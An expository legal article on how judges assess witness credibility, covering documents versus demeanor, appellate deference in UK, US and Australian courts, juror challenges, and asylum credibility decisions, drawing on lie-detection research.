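UK Human Rights Blog's *Judging people* (2013) also sets out Bingham's five tests for deciding whether a witness is lying. The first three are whether the testimony is consistent with facts that are agreed or clearly proved, with itself, and with what the witness has said on other occasions. The fourth is the witness's honesty about matters unrelated to the case, and the last is demeanor.

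Bingham's essay has been very influential. Leggatt found more than 50 judgments that refer to it. He points out that Bingham and the judges he quoted relied entirely on their own experience in court, because there was little research on lie detection in 1985 and lawyers couldn't easily get it.

Other judges had been working out what to use instead of demeanor. In Onassis v Vergottis (1968), Lord Pearce said that an honest witness may have misunderstood a conversation, forgotten it, or come to misremember it through wishful thinking. He therefore considered documents from the time "always of the utmost importance." In The Ocean Frost (1985), a fraud case, Robert Goff wrote that he always tested witnesses against facts proved independently of their testimony, especially documents, and considered their motives and the overall probabilities. *The importance of contemporary documents*, an article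 from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes both judgments at length.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal in Canada had reached a similar view earlier, in Faryna v. Chorny (1951), holding that the real test of a story is whether it fits the probabilities that a practical, informed person would recognize in that place and those conditions. Alexi's *The evidence of a witness is a test of credibility* quotes the court's warning that justice would depend on "the best actors in the witness box" if judges relied only on who seemed more sincere.

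### Two different reasons for distrust

George Leggatt wrote the leading judgments on both grounds. The first, Gestmin v Credit Suisse (2013), was a commercial case that depended partly on what people remembered of old conversations. *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013) explains that people rewrite their memories each time they recall them. They can even remember events that never happened or that happened to someone else. Memories of past beliefs are especially unreliable, because people revise them to match what they believe now.

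Litigation makes this worse. A witness usually wants to help the side that called him. A lawyer drafts his statement, often years after the events, and the witness rereads it with the case documents before he testifies. By then he may be remembering the statement instead of the events. The New Law Journal reports that a later practice direction requires lawyers to keep records, which encourages them to prepare such statements properly.

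Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial trial should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and should instead draw inferences from documents and known or probable facts. He thought cross-examination was still useful for testing the documents and for learning about a witness's personality, motives and working habits.

The second judgment, *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), concerned an asylum seeker whose tribunal had taken a long time to decide his case. In *Sambasivam v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1999), the Court of Appeal had held that a three-month delay justified a new hearing, because the tribunal's impression of the people involved would have faded. Leggatt doubted that such impressions were worth preserving. Citing Wellborn's review of the research, he warned that judges who gave them significant weight might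 be acting on prejudice. According to a summary of *SS (Sri Lanka)*, the court ruled that a delay was a reason to overturn a decision only if it had made the decision unsafe.

The asylum seeker's lawyer had argued that immigration judges become expert at reading people of many nationalities. Leggatt accepted that these judges learn useful things about other cultures, but called it hubristic to think that seeing many Tamil witnesses gives a judge special insight into whether the next one is honest.

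*Gestmin* gives judges a reason to doubt what an honest witness remembers, however sincere and certain she is, while *SS (Sri Lanka)* gives them a reason to ignore how she looks and sounds, though they can still learn a great deal from what she says. If she had made a note an hour after a conversation, judges would have much less reason to worry about her memory of it, but she could still have lied in the note.

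In his 2022 lecture, Leggatt reported that an honest manner affects whether people believe a speaker more than twice as much as actual honesty does. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in *SS (Sri Lanka)* that people do not generally rely on demeanor to detect lies, but on whether a story is illogical, implausible or thin. The lecture gives judges a stronger reason for caution, because it suggests that demeanor will influence them unless they guard against it.

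### The method in five steps

Taken together, these judgments suggest an order for deciding a disputed fact.

1. List the facts that nobody disputes or that reliable evidence has settled, with their dates.
2. Read the documents that people wrote at the time. Emails and messages within one side are often the most revealing, because people are less guarded with colleagues. A missing document can matter too, if the witness's account would have produced one and the witness's side was responsible for supplying it.
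3. Compare each witness's account with those facts and documents, with what the witness said earlier, and with itself.
4. Ask what each witness stood to gain, and how likely each account is given the undisputed facts and the ordinary course of events. Lawyers call this likelihood inherent probability.
5. Ask whether the witness's manner could add anything.

A judge who first decides that a witness is honest may then try to explain the documents away. In a 2020 case described by 33 Bedford Row, a medical tribunal had to decide whether a cosmetic surgeon, Dr. Dutta, had offered a patient a discount ten years earlier. The tribunal found the patient "emphatic and assured" and worked out a version of events that the documents did not rule out. When a lawyer showed her authentic documents that contradicted her, she insisted that someone must have faked them.

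Justice Warby ruled that the tribunal had made an error of principle by asking "do we believe her?" about the patient before considering the documents. It had also treated her confidence as a sign of accuracy, as many jurors do. Warby thought she was trying to hold on to an account she believed, and he did not suggest that she was lying.

### A builder's claim to a third of the profits

A recent contract dispute shows how the steps work. Audrey and Edward Marshall owned a hotel in Trowbridge and wanted to turn it into four houses. Their builder, Eamonn Wynne, claimed that by February 8, 2019 they had orally agreed to pay his costs, a salary of £1,500 a week and a third of the profits. The Marshalls said they had agreed only to an ordinary building contract. Paul Matthews, a judge in Bristol, rejected Wynne's claim in 2025, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in July 2026 (Falk, 2026,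 *E J W Builders Limited & Anor v Audrey Marshall & Ors*).

Several facts were clear. The Marshalls had planning permission by November 2018. A businessman who had considered buying the hotel lost interest by the start of February 2019. Building began on June 10, and the houses sold in 2021 and 2022. About £438,000 was left after costs, so a third would have been worth about £146,000.

The documents were less clear, and several of them seemed to help Wynne.

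| Date | Document | How it helped Wynne | Why it was not conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2019 | Wynne's message to a finance broker | He wrote that he had "the build cost plus a share in the profits" | It showed what he believed or wanted the broker to believe |
| June 2019 | Emails to his solicitors | They described an equal three-way split of the profits | They asked the solicitors to draw up a contract for it |
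| June 17, 2019 | Building contract | None | It set a price of £825,000 and did not mention profits |
| August 7, 2019 | An email from his solicitor about a meeting | Mrs. Marshall had suggested a gift to him on completion | It showed that they had discussed extra money, not that they had agreed on it |
| January 2020 | Profit forecast for lenders | It had a line headed "Partners Split" | Wynne's surveyor prepared it, and there was little sign that the Marshalls approved it |
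| February 2020 | An email from the Marshalls' solicitor | It mentioned a one-third share for Wynne's company | Wynne was then offering his own property as security for a loan |

Wynne's account fitted these documents badly in places. The judge accepted evidence that the parties were not properly introduced until March, after the date of the supposed agreement. Wynne also kept changing his evidence about whether he had signed the building contract. The Marshalls' account fitted the contract, but they had to explain why their own solicitor later wrote about sharing profits. The judge accepted that this was a new proposal, connected with Wynne's offer of security, and that it went no further.

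Both sides had a financial motive, so motive alone could not decide the case. The judge thought it improbable that the Marshalls would promise away a third of the profits within days of losing the businessman, when they needed the money for their retirement. This is the most debatable step in the judge's reasoning, because owners who are short of money may well offer a builder a share of the profits. Wynne's lawyer challenged the finding on appeal.

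The judge described Mrs. Marshall and her son as "businesslike" and Wynne as confused. A transcript would show Wynne's changing answers, but a businesslike manner is weak evidence of honesty. The judge concluded that Wynne had persuaded himself that the Marshalls had agreed, not that he was lying.

Even if Wynne might have been lying, Wynne's manner could have added little to the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge thought there was a 20 percent chance of such an agreement, and that the documents were twice as likely to exist with an agreement as without one. The documents would raise the chance to 33 percent. If Wynne then struck the judge as honest, and the judge was as accurate as the typical observer in experiments, the chance would rise only to about 37 percent. That would still be too low, because Wynne had to show that an agreement was more likely than not.

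On appeal, Wynne's side relied on the *Gestmin* preference for documents. Falk replied that documents often deserve significant weight but are "only part of an overall picture," along with testimony, motive and inherent probability. *New Judgment* (2026), an article from South Square, the chambers of the Marshalls' barristers, takes this to mean that documents do not always outweigh witness testimony.

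### When a judge relies too heavily on documents

In *Martin v Kogan* (2019), the Court of Appeal had already considered a case in which the trial judge took *Gestmin* too far. A former couple disagreed about who had written the screenplay for the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. Nicholas Martin said he was the sole author, while Julia Kogan, an opera singer, said they had developed the story together. The trial judge understood *Gestmin* as an instruction to place little or no reliance on their memories, and decided from the documents that Martin was the only author.

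But couples do not keep written records of their conversations. The appeal judges compared the problem to two people solving a crossword together. It may be easy to say who called out an answer first, but hard to say who contributed to it if they had been discussing the clue.

The trial judge had also misread affectionate messages by taking them out of context. Kogan had told Martin in an email that the project was "totally your baby." She explained that she was being tactful because her criticisms were irritating him. When he finished the second draft, she praised him for making something from nothing but his own talent. The appeal judges thought this was ordinary encouragement, since she was unlikely to congratulate him on what he had achieved with her help.

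The judge had also used the documents selectively, failing to mention a draft email in which Martin said that Kogan was intimately involved in developing the main character. The Court of Appeal held that Gestmin sets no general rule for assessing evidence, that Leggatt's remarks were about commercial cases, and that a judge who disbelieves sworn testimony must explain why. A different judge retried the case and ruled in 2021 that Kogan was a joint author with a 20 percent share.

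### Cases with few documents

Abuse within a family may leave no documents. Tribunals often lack documents too, and Genn (2016), in *Assessing credibility*, notes that demeanor may then become central to the decision. In a 2021 family case, the Court of Appeal said that where documents are unlikely to settle the facts, a judge may consider the impression a witness made, while allowing for the stress of testifying.

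But demeanor is no more accurate when better evidence is lacking. A judge can still compare what a child told a teacher with what the child later told the police, check both against medical records, and ask whether the accused adult's explanation fits the injuries. Small differences between accounts may reflect ordinary memory failure. If the judge still can't say that the allegation is more likely true than not, the person or authority making it has not proved it.

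Family judges have disagreed about how much weight to give demeanor. Leggatt describes two cases decided five days apart in July 2022. In each, a baby had been injured and the father was a suspect. One judge reminded herself that demeanor is an unsafe guide to honesty. The other seems to have given substantial weight to her impression that the father was "honest" and "wholly believable."

A judge who distrusts demeanor still has to evaluate the testimony. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal set aside findings that someone had deliberately injured two young children. The trial judge had misinterpreted medical evidence, left an important factual dispute unresolved and failed to evaluate the parents' evidence adequately, according to Solicitors Journal's *B and G (Fact-Finding)* (2026).

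### Documents written to mislead

People can also lie in writing. Someone who realizes he has caused an accident may start writing an excuse within minutes, and a court may later treat his note as a contemporary record. 33 Bedford Row suggests asking whether the writer already knew the record would matter, whether it served his interests, and whether someone could have persuaded him to write something inaccurate. Records kept by a bank or another institution with no interest in the dispute are usually more reliable.

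A note written honestly can also be wrong. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes two apparently honest witnesses who disagreed about what someone had said at a meeting eight years earlier. One of them had written a note within a day. Eight years of forgetting could not have affected it, but if its author had misunderstood the conversation, the note would record the misunderstanding.

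Judges sometimes give testimony more weight than technical evidence about a document. In March 2026 a High Court judge had to decide whether a settlement agreement was genuine, which would determine who owned a property company. She preferred the witnesses' evidence to a forensic expert's, because the expert had formed an opinion without considering the surrounding facts, according to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited* (2026).

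The method also takes time. Judges in commercial cases can usually read the main documents before the trial. But *Phipson*, a leading textbook on evidence, notes that county court judges who hear one short trial after another may not be able to, so they may see and hear a witness before reading anything that could contradict him.

### Whose idea of what is probable?

Judges have to rely partly on their own experience to decide what people would ordinarily do. A judge who has always used banks and lawyers may doubt that a woman lent her cousin £20,000 in cash without a receipt. In some families such loans are normal, and asking for a receipt would be an insult. Bingham's warning about norms of behavior applies here too, since a judge can be as wrong about how people lend money as about how they react to an accusation.

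Still, an assumption about probability is easier to challenge than an impression of someone's face. If the judge writes that nobody would lend so much without a receipt, the woman's lawyer can point to her earlier loans or call relatives who lend money in the same way. It is hard to know what evidence could rebut a finding that she seemed shifty. Judges should therefore state their assumptions about probability during the trial, while the witnesses can still respond.

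### How far practice has changed

In a 2018 family court decision reproduced by Suesspicious Minds, a judge said that the Judicial College teaches English judges to be very cautious about demeanor. He let a witness testify by video link even though the father, whom she accused of abuse, wanted to observe her manner.

Some judges still consider demeanor. In one commercial case, the judge called a "dogmatic preference" for documents unhelpful and listed demeanor among his three main tests of credibility, according to Mondaq's *Toppan Holdings Ltd & Anor v Augusta 2008 LLP*. In 2026 the Court of Appeal left in place a judge's rejection of an alleged oral agreement for half of a company's shares. Solicitors Journal's *Singh v Bains* reports that the judge's views of the witnesses were partly based on demeanor. Leggatt observed in his lecture that judges still commonly record their impression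 of each witness, which would be pointless if they gave those impressions no weight.

Vincent Denault and the law lecturer Danielle Bozin examined 602 Australian cases from 1986 to 2020 and found 45 in which judges explicitly used a witness's "body language" to assess credibility, 31 at trial and 14 on appeal. In a third of the 45, the references were too vague for a reader to tell what the judge had seen. Some lawyers in these cases cited discredited signs such as avoiding eye contact, while others urged caution, particularly about Aboriginal witnesses, according to Newswise.

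The 45 cases are about 7 percent of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often Australian judges rely on demeanor. A judge might write that a witness was hesitant or evasive without using the words "body language," and Denault suspects that the study found only a small fraction of the relevant cases. Some of the references may have made little difference to the result. Denault has found similar problems in Quebec.

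British Columbia shows how slowly practice can change. Its courts have had a warning against relying *solely* on demeanor since Faryna v. Chorny in 1951. Judges could still use demeanor alongside other evidence, as the judge in Garib v. Randhawa did in 2019.

Even if judges mentioned demeanor less often, that would not prove they had stopped relying on it. A judge who dislikes a witness's manner may look harder for inconsistencies in the testimony, and then cite only those as reasons. Researchers could test for this by giving some judges a video of a witness and others only the transcript, then comparing their decisions and written reasons.

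## Reviewing a credibility finding on appeal

The side that loses a trial may argue on appeal that the judge believed the wrong witness. Appeal judges almost never hear the witness themselves. They read the transcript, the exhibits and the trial judge's reasons, and usually leave the finding in place unless it is clearly wrong. Lawyers call this deference and have traditionally justified it by pointing out that only the trial judge saw the witness.

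### The American standard

Under Rule 52(a)(6) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may set aside a factual finding by a judge sitting without a jury only if the finding is "clearly erroneous." The court must also "give due regard to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility." A jury's finding is even harder to overturn, because it stands if any reasonable jury could have reached it.

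The standard explanation of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A 39-year-old schoolteacher had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programs. The four men on the hiring committee chose a 24-year-old man with a degree in physical education, while the only woman, Auddie Boone, voted for the teacher. The trial judge found that the city had rejected the teacher because of her sex, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision.

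The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. An appeal court can overturn a finding only if it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake, and when the evidence supports two reasonable conclusions, the trial judge may choose either. The trial judge had thought the job covered recreation of every kind, which favored the teacher's broad experience. The appeal judges thought it was mainly about athletics. Both interpretations were reasonable, so the trial judge's stood, even though it had nothing to do with anyone's demeanor. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but left open whether the same deference applies when a finding rests entirely on documents.

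Another finding did depend on how a witness spoke. Boone testified that the teacher was the only candidate the committee had seriously asked how a spouse felt about the job. She also recalled making a "comment" to the successful candidate about his new bride. The appeal court took this as proof that the committee had asked him too, while the trial judge thought Boone had been joking. The Supreme Court said it was impossible to tell from the paper record who was right, but that Boone's tone of voice as she testified might have settled the question.

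In *Anderson*, the Court required even greater deference to findings about credibility. If a judge believes one of two witnesses who both tell coherent, plausible stories, and no outside evidence contradicts the one he believes, his choice "can virtually never be clear error." But an appeal court may still reject a finding, even one the judge calls a judgment of credibility, if documents contradict the witness or the story makes no sense. Zobrosky objects in the Indiana Law Journal that under *Anderson* an appeal court could uphold any plausible finding, even one that gives too little protection to someone's constitutional rights.

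### Evidence that has disappeared

In *Dyer v. Macdougall* (1952), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit considered how much demeanor could prove when an appeals court cannot see it. Raymond Dyer claimed that Albert MacDougall had told a lawyer that Dyer had sent "a blackmailing letter," and that MacDougall's wife had told Dyer's sister-in-law the same thing. Dyer had heard neither remark. The MacDougalls denied making them, and the lawyer and the sister-in-law denied hearing them. Dyer could have won at trial only if jurors had watched these denials and concluded from the witnesses' demeanor that the remarks had been made.

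Hand thought jurors could rationally take a witness's denial as proof of the opposite if the witness gave it with enough "hesitation, discomfort, arrogance or defiance." He also acknowledged that appeal courts had upheld findings on the assumption that demeanor "may have turned the scale." But by the time of an appeal, that evidence "has disappeared." If demeanor alone could prove a case, no appeal court could check whether a trial judge had been right to let the jury decide it. Hand therefore ruled against Dyer. He accepted that this might very rarely deprive someone of a justified verdict, but thought it more important that appeal courts could review the trial judge's decision.

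Judge Jerome Frank agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He argued that a judge who is asked to take a case away from the jury must assume that the jurors would interpret demeanor in the plaintiff's favor. The judge's own impression of the witnesses therefore doesn't matter, and an appeal court can make the same assumption.

The accuracy research provides a simpler reason for Hand's result. Suppose there was initially a 10 percent chance that the MacDougalls had made the remarks, and all four witnesses then looked dishonest when they denied it. If each impression had the usual likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the errors were independent, the chance would rise only to 19 percent. An unusually transparent liar might justify more confidence, but an appeal court cannot know whether the jurors saw one.

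In a labor case, the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted Hand's words about hesitation and defiance. The danger of applying them is clearer in a criminal case such as the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Y Zeigler*. The prosecution's evidence was too weak to prove guilt, but the defendant testified and the jury convicted. The defendant's manner may have persuaded jurors that the truth was the opposite of the testimony, but the court refused to uphold the conviction on that assumption. Otherwise, defendants who testified could hardly ever win an appeal for lack of evidence, because demeanor that the appellate judges never saw might always have supplied the missing proof.

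### Testing the argument from demeanor

The traditional case for deference has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The trial judge saw and heard the witness.
2. Seeing and hearing a witness helps a judge decide whether the witness is honest.
3. The record cannot preserve what the judge saw and heard.
4. The appeal court is therefore in a worse position to decide whom to believe.

The first premise is usually true, though a judge's memory of a witness may fade before the decision. In *SS (Sri Lanka)*, Leggatt doubted that such impressions were worth preserving.

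Wellborn challenged the second premise in 1991, before the largest reviews of the research. In a 1968 experiment he describes, people judged interviews with students suspected of altering an exam. Those who heard or read the interviews were right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who watched. But the students were playing roles, and each group judged just four interviews, so the gap may reflect a few odd performances.

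In a 1979 experiment, criminal justice students told real lies, believing that their success might affect their letters of recommendation. When they answered factual questions, observers who watched full color video with sound were right about whether they were lying 63.7 percent of the time, and people who read the transcript were right 62.5 percent of the time. The difference was not significant, which fits the later finding that readers do about as well as people who see and hear the speaker.

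Wellborn also asked whether demeanor reveals honest mistakes. In a 1989 study, researchers staged crimes and had volunteer lawyers question the eyewitnesses in a real courtroom, with no time limit. Mock jurors who watched the recordings voted to convict 68 percent of the time when the eyewitness had identified the right person, and 70 percent of the time when the eyewitness had identified an innocent one. Experienced lawyers did no better than law students at helping jurors tell accurate eyewitnesses from mistaken ones. How confident the eyewitness seemed influenced jurors most. Watching a confident eyewitness may therefore make a trial judge more certain about the testimony without making the judge any better at assessing it.

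The third premise, that appeal judges cannot see or hear the witness, is no longer true everywhere. Kentucky's trial courts have used video as their official record since the 1980s, so appeal judges there can watch the testimony. A camera may miss a witness's hands or a glance across the room, but it preserves the face and voice reasonably well.

This doesn't mean appeal judges should start judging demeanor themselves. They would rely on the same weak signs as the trial judge, probably with the same misplaced confidence. A recording is more useful for showing what a witness meant. An audio recording of Boone's testimony might have shown whether she was describing a joke, but it would have been a poor guide to whether she was telling the truth about it.

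Appeal judges who have only a transcript are worse placed to interpret an ambiguous remark, but the research gives little reason to think they are worse at judging whether someone is lying.

### Reasons to defer that do not depend on demeanor

Trial judges usually know the evidence better than appeal judges do. They hear all of it, often over several days, and can ask a witness to explain a confusing answer. Appeal judges mostly read the passages the lawyers select. An email that seems damning by itself may look innocent to someone who has heard how the sender and recipient usually wrote to each other.

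Reviewing every finding afresh would also cost a great deal and achieve little. Suppose trial and appeal judges, going by a witness's manner and a brief statement, are each right 54 percent of the time about whether the witness is lying. If one appeal judge's opinion replaced the trial judge's, accuracy would still be 54 percent. Even a majority vote of three appeal judges whose errors were independent would raise it only to 56 percent.

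In *Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court added that the parties have already worked to persuade one judge and should not have to persuade three more. It also argued that trial judges become experts at finding facts. Experience may help them organize complicated evidence, but it has not made people noticeably better at detecting lies.

Finality is another reason for restraint on appeal. If appeal courts readily substituted their own view of the facts, more losing parties would appeal, and winners would wait longer for a final result. Justice Virginia Bell of the High Court of Australia said in a 2014 speech that even if trial judges have no advantage in assessing testimony, courts would still have to consider whether finality justifies restraint. Appeal courts also correct legal errors and settle the law for later cases, and they would have less time for this if they retried the facts.

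These reasons apply as much to a finding based on invoices as to one based on a witness's demeanor. They support the ordinary "clearly erroneous" rule, but not the extra deference that *Anderson* gives to findings about credibility. Wellborn similarly would keep the ordinary rule, but he argues that when the record shows a clear mistake, an appeal court should not uphold the finding because the witness's demeanor might explain it.

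### Skid marks against a believed witness

In *Fox v Percy* (2003), Australia's highest court, the High Court, gave appeal judges more freedom to reject a credibility finding. Barbara Fox was riding a horse that collided with a van. The trial judge believed her claim that the van was on the wrong side of the road, but the van had left skid marks on its correct side. An appeal court reversed the decision, and the High Court upheld the reversal.

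Earlier Australian decisions had let appeal courts reject a credibility finding that contradicted established facts or was glaringly improbable. *Fox v Percy* put more weight on the appeal court's duty to examine the evidence for itself, even when the trial judge had relied on a witness's credibility. According to the main judgment, Australian judges, like their English colleagues, were turning to documents, established facts and the logic of events, partly because research had cast doubt on anyone's ability to recognize lies from appearances.

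Outside evidence can also protect an honest witness who makes a terrible impression. In Bar News (2023), a journal for barristers in New South Wales, a barrister recalls a witness who seemed unable to answer even simple questions and was warned that he might be in contempt of court. Independent facts supported him, and the barrister has no doubt that without them a judgment based on demeanor would have gone against him.

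The Australian change has limits. Bar News' *The problem with fact finding* quotes later High Court decisions, including *Queensland v Masson* (2020), that still require respect for a trial judge's impression of a witness. Physical evidence such as skid marks can show that a finding is wrong, but many disputes have no evidence of that kind.

An appeal court that rejects a finding must also choose between deciding the case itself and ordering a new trial, because showing that a judge had poor reasons for a finding does not always show what the right finding would be. In *Fox v Percy*, the physical evidence allowed the appeal court to decide the case itself. In a 2006 case, Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia thought a Western Australian appeal court had been right to reverse the trial judge but should have ordered a new trial.

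### Why judges should say what they saw

How much an appeal court can check depends on how the trial judge explains the finding. In Garib v. Randhawa, the judge described the fidgeting and neck-scratching that counted against a witness. If the judge had written only, "Having observed his demeanor, I give his evidence little weight," an appeal court could not have told whether the witness had scratched his neck or given a series of evasive answers, and might have deferred to whatever the judge had seen.

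Because the judge listed the behaviors, a lawyer could argue that fidgeting has almost no connection with lying. An appeal court could then disregard those behaviors and ask whether the rest of the evidence supported the finding.

A duty to make findings does not always produce that much detail. Minnesota's version of the American rule, *Rule 52. Findings by the Court* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes), requires judges to "find the facts specially," but a judge could specify that the light was red without explaining why one driver was more believable than the other. A more useful rule would require judges to describe any behavior they relied on, what they inferred from it and the other evidence for the finding. Some judges might leave out the impression that swayed them, perhaps without realizing it, but an appeal court could at least check whether the stated reasons were good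 enough.

### Jurors excluded for their demeanor

American trial judges also have to assess demeanor before any witness testifies. Lawyers may reject a set number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. But since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor suspected of rejecting someone because of race has had to give another reason, and the judge must decide whether it is genuine. A prosecutor can easily invent a reason such as "she seemed hostile," which the judge will find hard to check.

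In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), a death penalty case, the prosecutor rejected all five Black candidates who remained in the jury pool after the judge had excused others. He said he rejected one of them, a student teacher named Jeffrey Brooks, because Brooks had looked very nervous and because he might rush to a verdict to get back to his teaching. The judge allowed the rejection without saying which reason he accepted or whether he had noticed any nervousness.

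The US Supreme Court refused to assume that the trial judge had believed the prosecutor's claim that Brooks was nervous. The judge might not have remembered Brooks's demeanor, since the prosecutor rejected Brooks a day after the questioning. The prosecutor's other reason, that jury service would conflict with Brooks's student teaching, was unconvincing because Brooks's dean saw no problem with the absence and the prosecutor had accepted white jurors with conflicts that seemed at least as serious. The Court overturned Snyder's conviction. If the judge had written "I also saw that Brooks was nervous," Snyder would have had a much harder appeal, although that sentence would not have shown that nervousness was the prosecutor's real reason.

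*Thaler v. Haynes* (2010) concerned whether a judge may accept a lawyer's account of a prospective juror's demeanor without having observed it himself. At a murder trial in Texas, one judge presided while lawyers questioned prospective jurors individually, and another took over when the lawyers chose whom to reject. The prosecutor rejected a Black woman, saying she had not seemed to take the questioning seriously. The second judge accepted this explanation, although he had not seen her answer those questions. A federal appeal court thought *Snyder* required him to reject it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that none of its decisions had clearly established that a judge must reject such an explanation if he did not see the demeanor himself.

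That ruling was narrow, because federal courts can overturn a state conviction in such cases only if the state court violated clearly established law or badly misjudged the facts. Still, it let a demeanor-based explanation stand even though the first premise of the traditional argument was false. The judge had seen the prosecutor, and the Supreme Court has often said that a lawyer's demeanor may be the best evidence of whether his explanation is sincere. The research gives little support for relying on demeanor in this way. Comparing the rejected juror with those the prosecutor accepted, as the Court did in *Snyder*, is a better test, and an appeal court can repeat it from the transcript.

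## Deciding an asylum claim

An official deciding an asylum claim may have little evidence except the applicant's story, whereas an appeal court can compare a driver's story with skid marks. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The official, who may never have visited the applicant's country, has to decide what happened to the applicant there and what would probably happen if they went back.

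People who flee seldom bring proof. Most asylum seekers in Sweden lack official documents, according to The Local's *Sweden asks psychology experts to help improve asylum assessments* (2017). Neighbors who saw an arrest are usually still in the country the applicant fled, and the police who made it are unlikely to confirm it. American law lets an applicant prove a claim with credible, persuasive and specific testimony alone, but an applicant the judge doesn't believe will probably lose. Most decisions to grant or refuse protection depend on credibility, according to *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination*.

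The official often hears the applicant through an interpreter and may have little time. The National Communication Association's *The Role of Nonverbal Behavior in Asylum Interviews and Hearings* describes a study by a researcher named Bishop, based on 39 interviews with asylum seekers, judges and officers. Bishop thinks large caseloads make American officials rely more on nonverbal behavior. A former immigration judge told Bishop that demeanor usually shouldn't affect the outcome, but that some judges consider it very important.

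### What the rules say about demeanor

The REAL ID Act of 2005 explicitly allows American immigration judges to base a credibility finding on demeanor. They must consider all the circumstances, but they may count an inconsistency against an applicant even if it does not go "to the heart of the applicant's claim." A man who describes his torture consistently can therefore lose credibility by giving inconsistent dates for a passport renewal. The federal appeals court in *Zou v. Garland* quotes these provisions and says it defers to the immigration judge's finding unless the finding is plainly unreasonable.

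The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, gives "special deference" to findings based on demeanor. But ILRC (2023), an American immigration law center, notes that the Board has sometimes refused to treat looking at the wall or table as proof of deception. The Board upheld a finding that an applicant had testified in a "rapid manner" in a case that also involved inconsistencies, an implausible story and no supporting evidence.

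A judge may distrust an asylum applicant both for sounding rehearsed and for hesitating. In Bi-Tong v. Bondi, described in Casemine's *Deference to Demeanor Findings and Totality Standard in Credibility Determinations*, the judge suspected that the applicant was following a script because his answers to his own lawyer closely matched his earlier statements. The judge also held against him his long pauses during cross-examination and inconsistencies between his testimony and a letter from his mother. An honest person who has rehearsed with a lawyer may also speak smoothly until he gets an unexpected question.

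Other authorities are more cautious. In 2012, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, told decision-makers not to infer an applicant's sexual orientation or gender identity from stereotypical behavior or appearance. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board similarly warns its adjudicators against relying on "feminized or masculinized appearance or mannerisms." Rehaag and Evans Cameron, in *Experimenting with Credibility in Refugee Adjudication*, add that Canadian courts have treated reliance on such stereotypes as a legal error for more than a decade. These warnings concern stereotypes about gay and transgender people, so they would not help an applicant whose claim was rejected because he paused too long.

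British guidance is broader. The 2023 version for recent claims says that an applicant's "general demeanour must not be used to assess credibility." Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Friesen point out in *The Effect of an ‘Appearance, Presentation and Demeanour’ Instruction* (2025) that this qualifies the 2015 wording. An official could take "general" to mean that they may still rely on a particular reaction, such as a wince at a question about the applicant's brother.

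The European Union's new procedure regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires an audio recording of the interview and an interviewer who can take account of the applicant's culture and vulnerability. A recording lets an appeal judge check whether a long pause came from the applicant or the interpreter. A companion regulation sets out when officials should accept statements that no document supports. The statements must be coherent, plausible and compatible with what is known about the country. The applicant must also be credible in general, and officials could still base that judgment on the applicant's manner. *Guideline 2026/2 on Taking Evidence from Appellants and Other Witnesses* (2026), from Ireland's protection appeals tribunal, draws on the companion regulation and on a guide to credibility written for judges.

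### Trauma, culture and interpretation

Post-traumatic stress can make a person look away, move restlessly or show little feeling, and observers may take these behaviors for signs of lying. In *The importance of looking credible*, Rogers, Fox and Herlihy tested how people interpret such behavior. They used four versions of an asylum interview in which an actor showed behaviors associated with trauma, deception, both or neither. Four groups of students, 118 in all, judged the applicant's credibility.

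When the actor showed only signs of trauma, the students readily recognized them and believed the applicant. When the actor also seemed nervous, they interpreted the mixture mainly as dishonesty, according to a summary by CSEL (2014). They found this applicant significantly less credible. A real survivor may well show both, since fear of being disbelieved also makes people nervous. The students' sympathy helped an applicant more if the applicant looked the way they expected a traumatized person to look.

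In *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) showed 392 people videos of actors and found that gaze aversion, body movements and a flat manner could each make a speaker seem less credible. An official who knows about an applicant's diagnosis may make allowances, but many applicants have never seen a psychologist.

Cultural rules against eye contact may matter especially in an asylum interview. The Public Justice Center, an American advocacy group, notes that these rules can apply particularly to eye contact with people in authority, and an asylum official has great authority over the applicant.

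Interpretation can create both hesitation and inconsistency. An applicant may pause because the interpreter used an unfamiliar word, or seem to evade a question because he heard a different one. If his word for "brother" also covers cousins, one interpreter may report that the army took his brother and another that it took his cousin. Dates may also change when someone converts them from another calendar.

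Video adds delays and dropped words to a hearing. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Virtual Hearings Circle Report* (2025) summarizes a one-day discussion of online hearings among twelve people, including two former refugee claimants and three refugee lawyers. They thought the format could make an official more likely to misunderstand or wrongly disbelieve someone, though a discussion can't show how often this happens. In *Virtually Incredible*, Bradley and Farber (2022) propose prohibiting American judges from disbelieving an applicant because of demeanor on video. Research on lie detection supports such a rule for in-person hearings too.

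### What officials believe about lying

The Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and his colleagues asked officials who handled asylum cases at Sweden's Migration Board what they thought liars do. *Practitioners' beliefs about deception*, by Stromwall, Granhag and Hartwig, reports that the officials mostly shared other people's beliefs, but thought a speaker's words were much more reliable than his behavior, which is closer to what the research shows.

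But overall, the officials' beliefs matched the research no better than students' beliefs did, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *More Lying*. The officials often declined to say whether a particular behavior was linked to lying, and they disagreed considerably with one another. Declining to answer may have been wise, since most behaviors have little or no connection with lying. The disagreement is more worrying, because an applicant who looks at the floor might do better with one official than with another.

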